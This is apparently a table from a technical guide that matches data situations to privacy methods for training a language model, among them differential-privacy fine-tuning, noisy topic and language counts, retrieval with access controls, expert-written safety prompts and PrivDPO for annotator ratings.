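| About 2,000 prompts | Public or model-written prompts, with noisy counts for about 20 topics | There is too little data for DP fine-tuning or detailed counts |
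| The model must know product facts | Retrieval from manuals | DP training transferred few facts, and manuals needn't contain customer data |
| Only some employees may know a fact | Retrieval with access controls | The fact stays out of the weights that everyone uses |
| Few prompts in a minority language | A noisy count for each language, then generation in that proportion | The count preserves the language's share if the generator writes it well |
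| Rare safety cases | Prompts written by experts who haven't read the logs | DP would probably remove the real cases |
| Annotators rate answers to DP synthetic prompts | PrivDPO | The prompts already have a guarantee, so only the ratings need more protection |
| Customers rate real conversations | DP training on whole examples, or no training on them | PrivDPO leaves the conversation unprotected |
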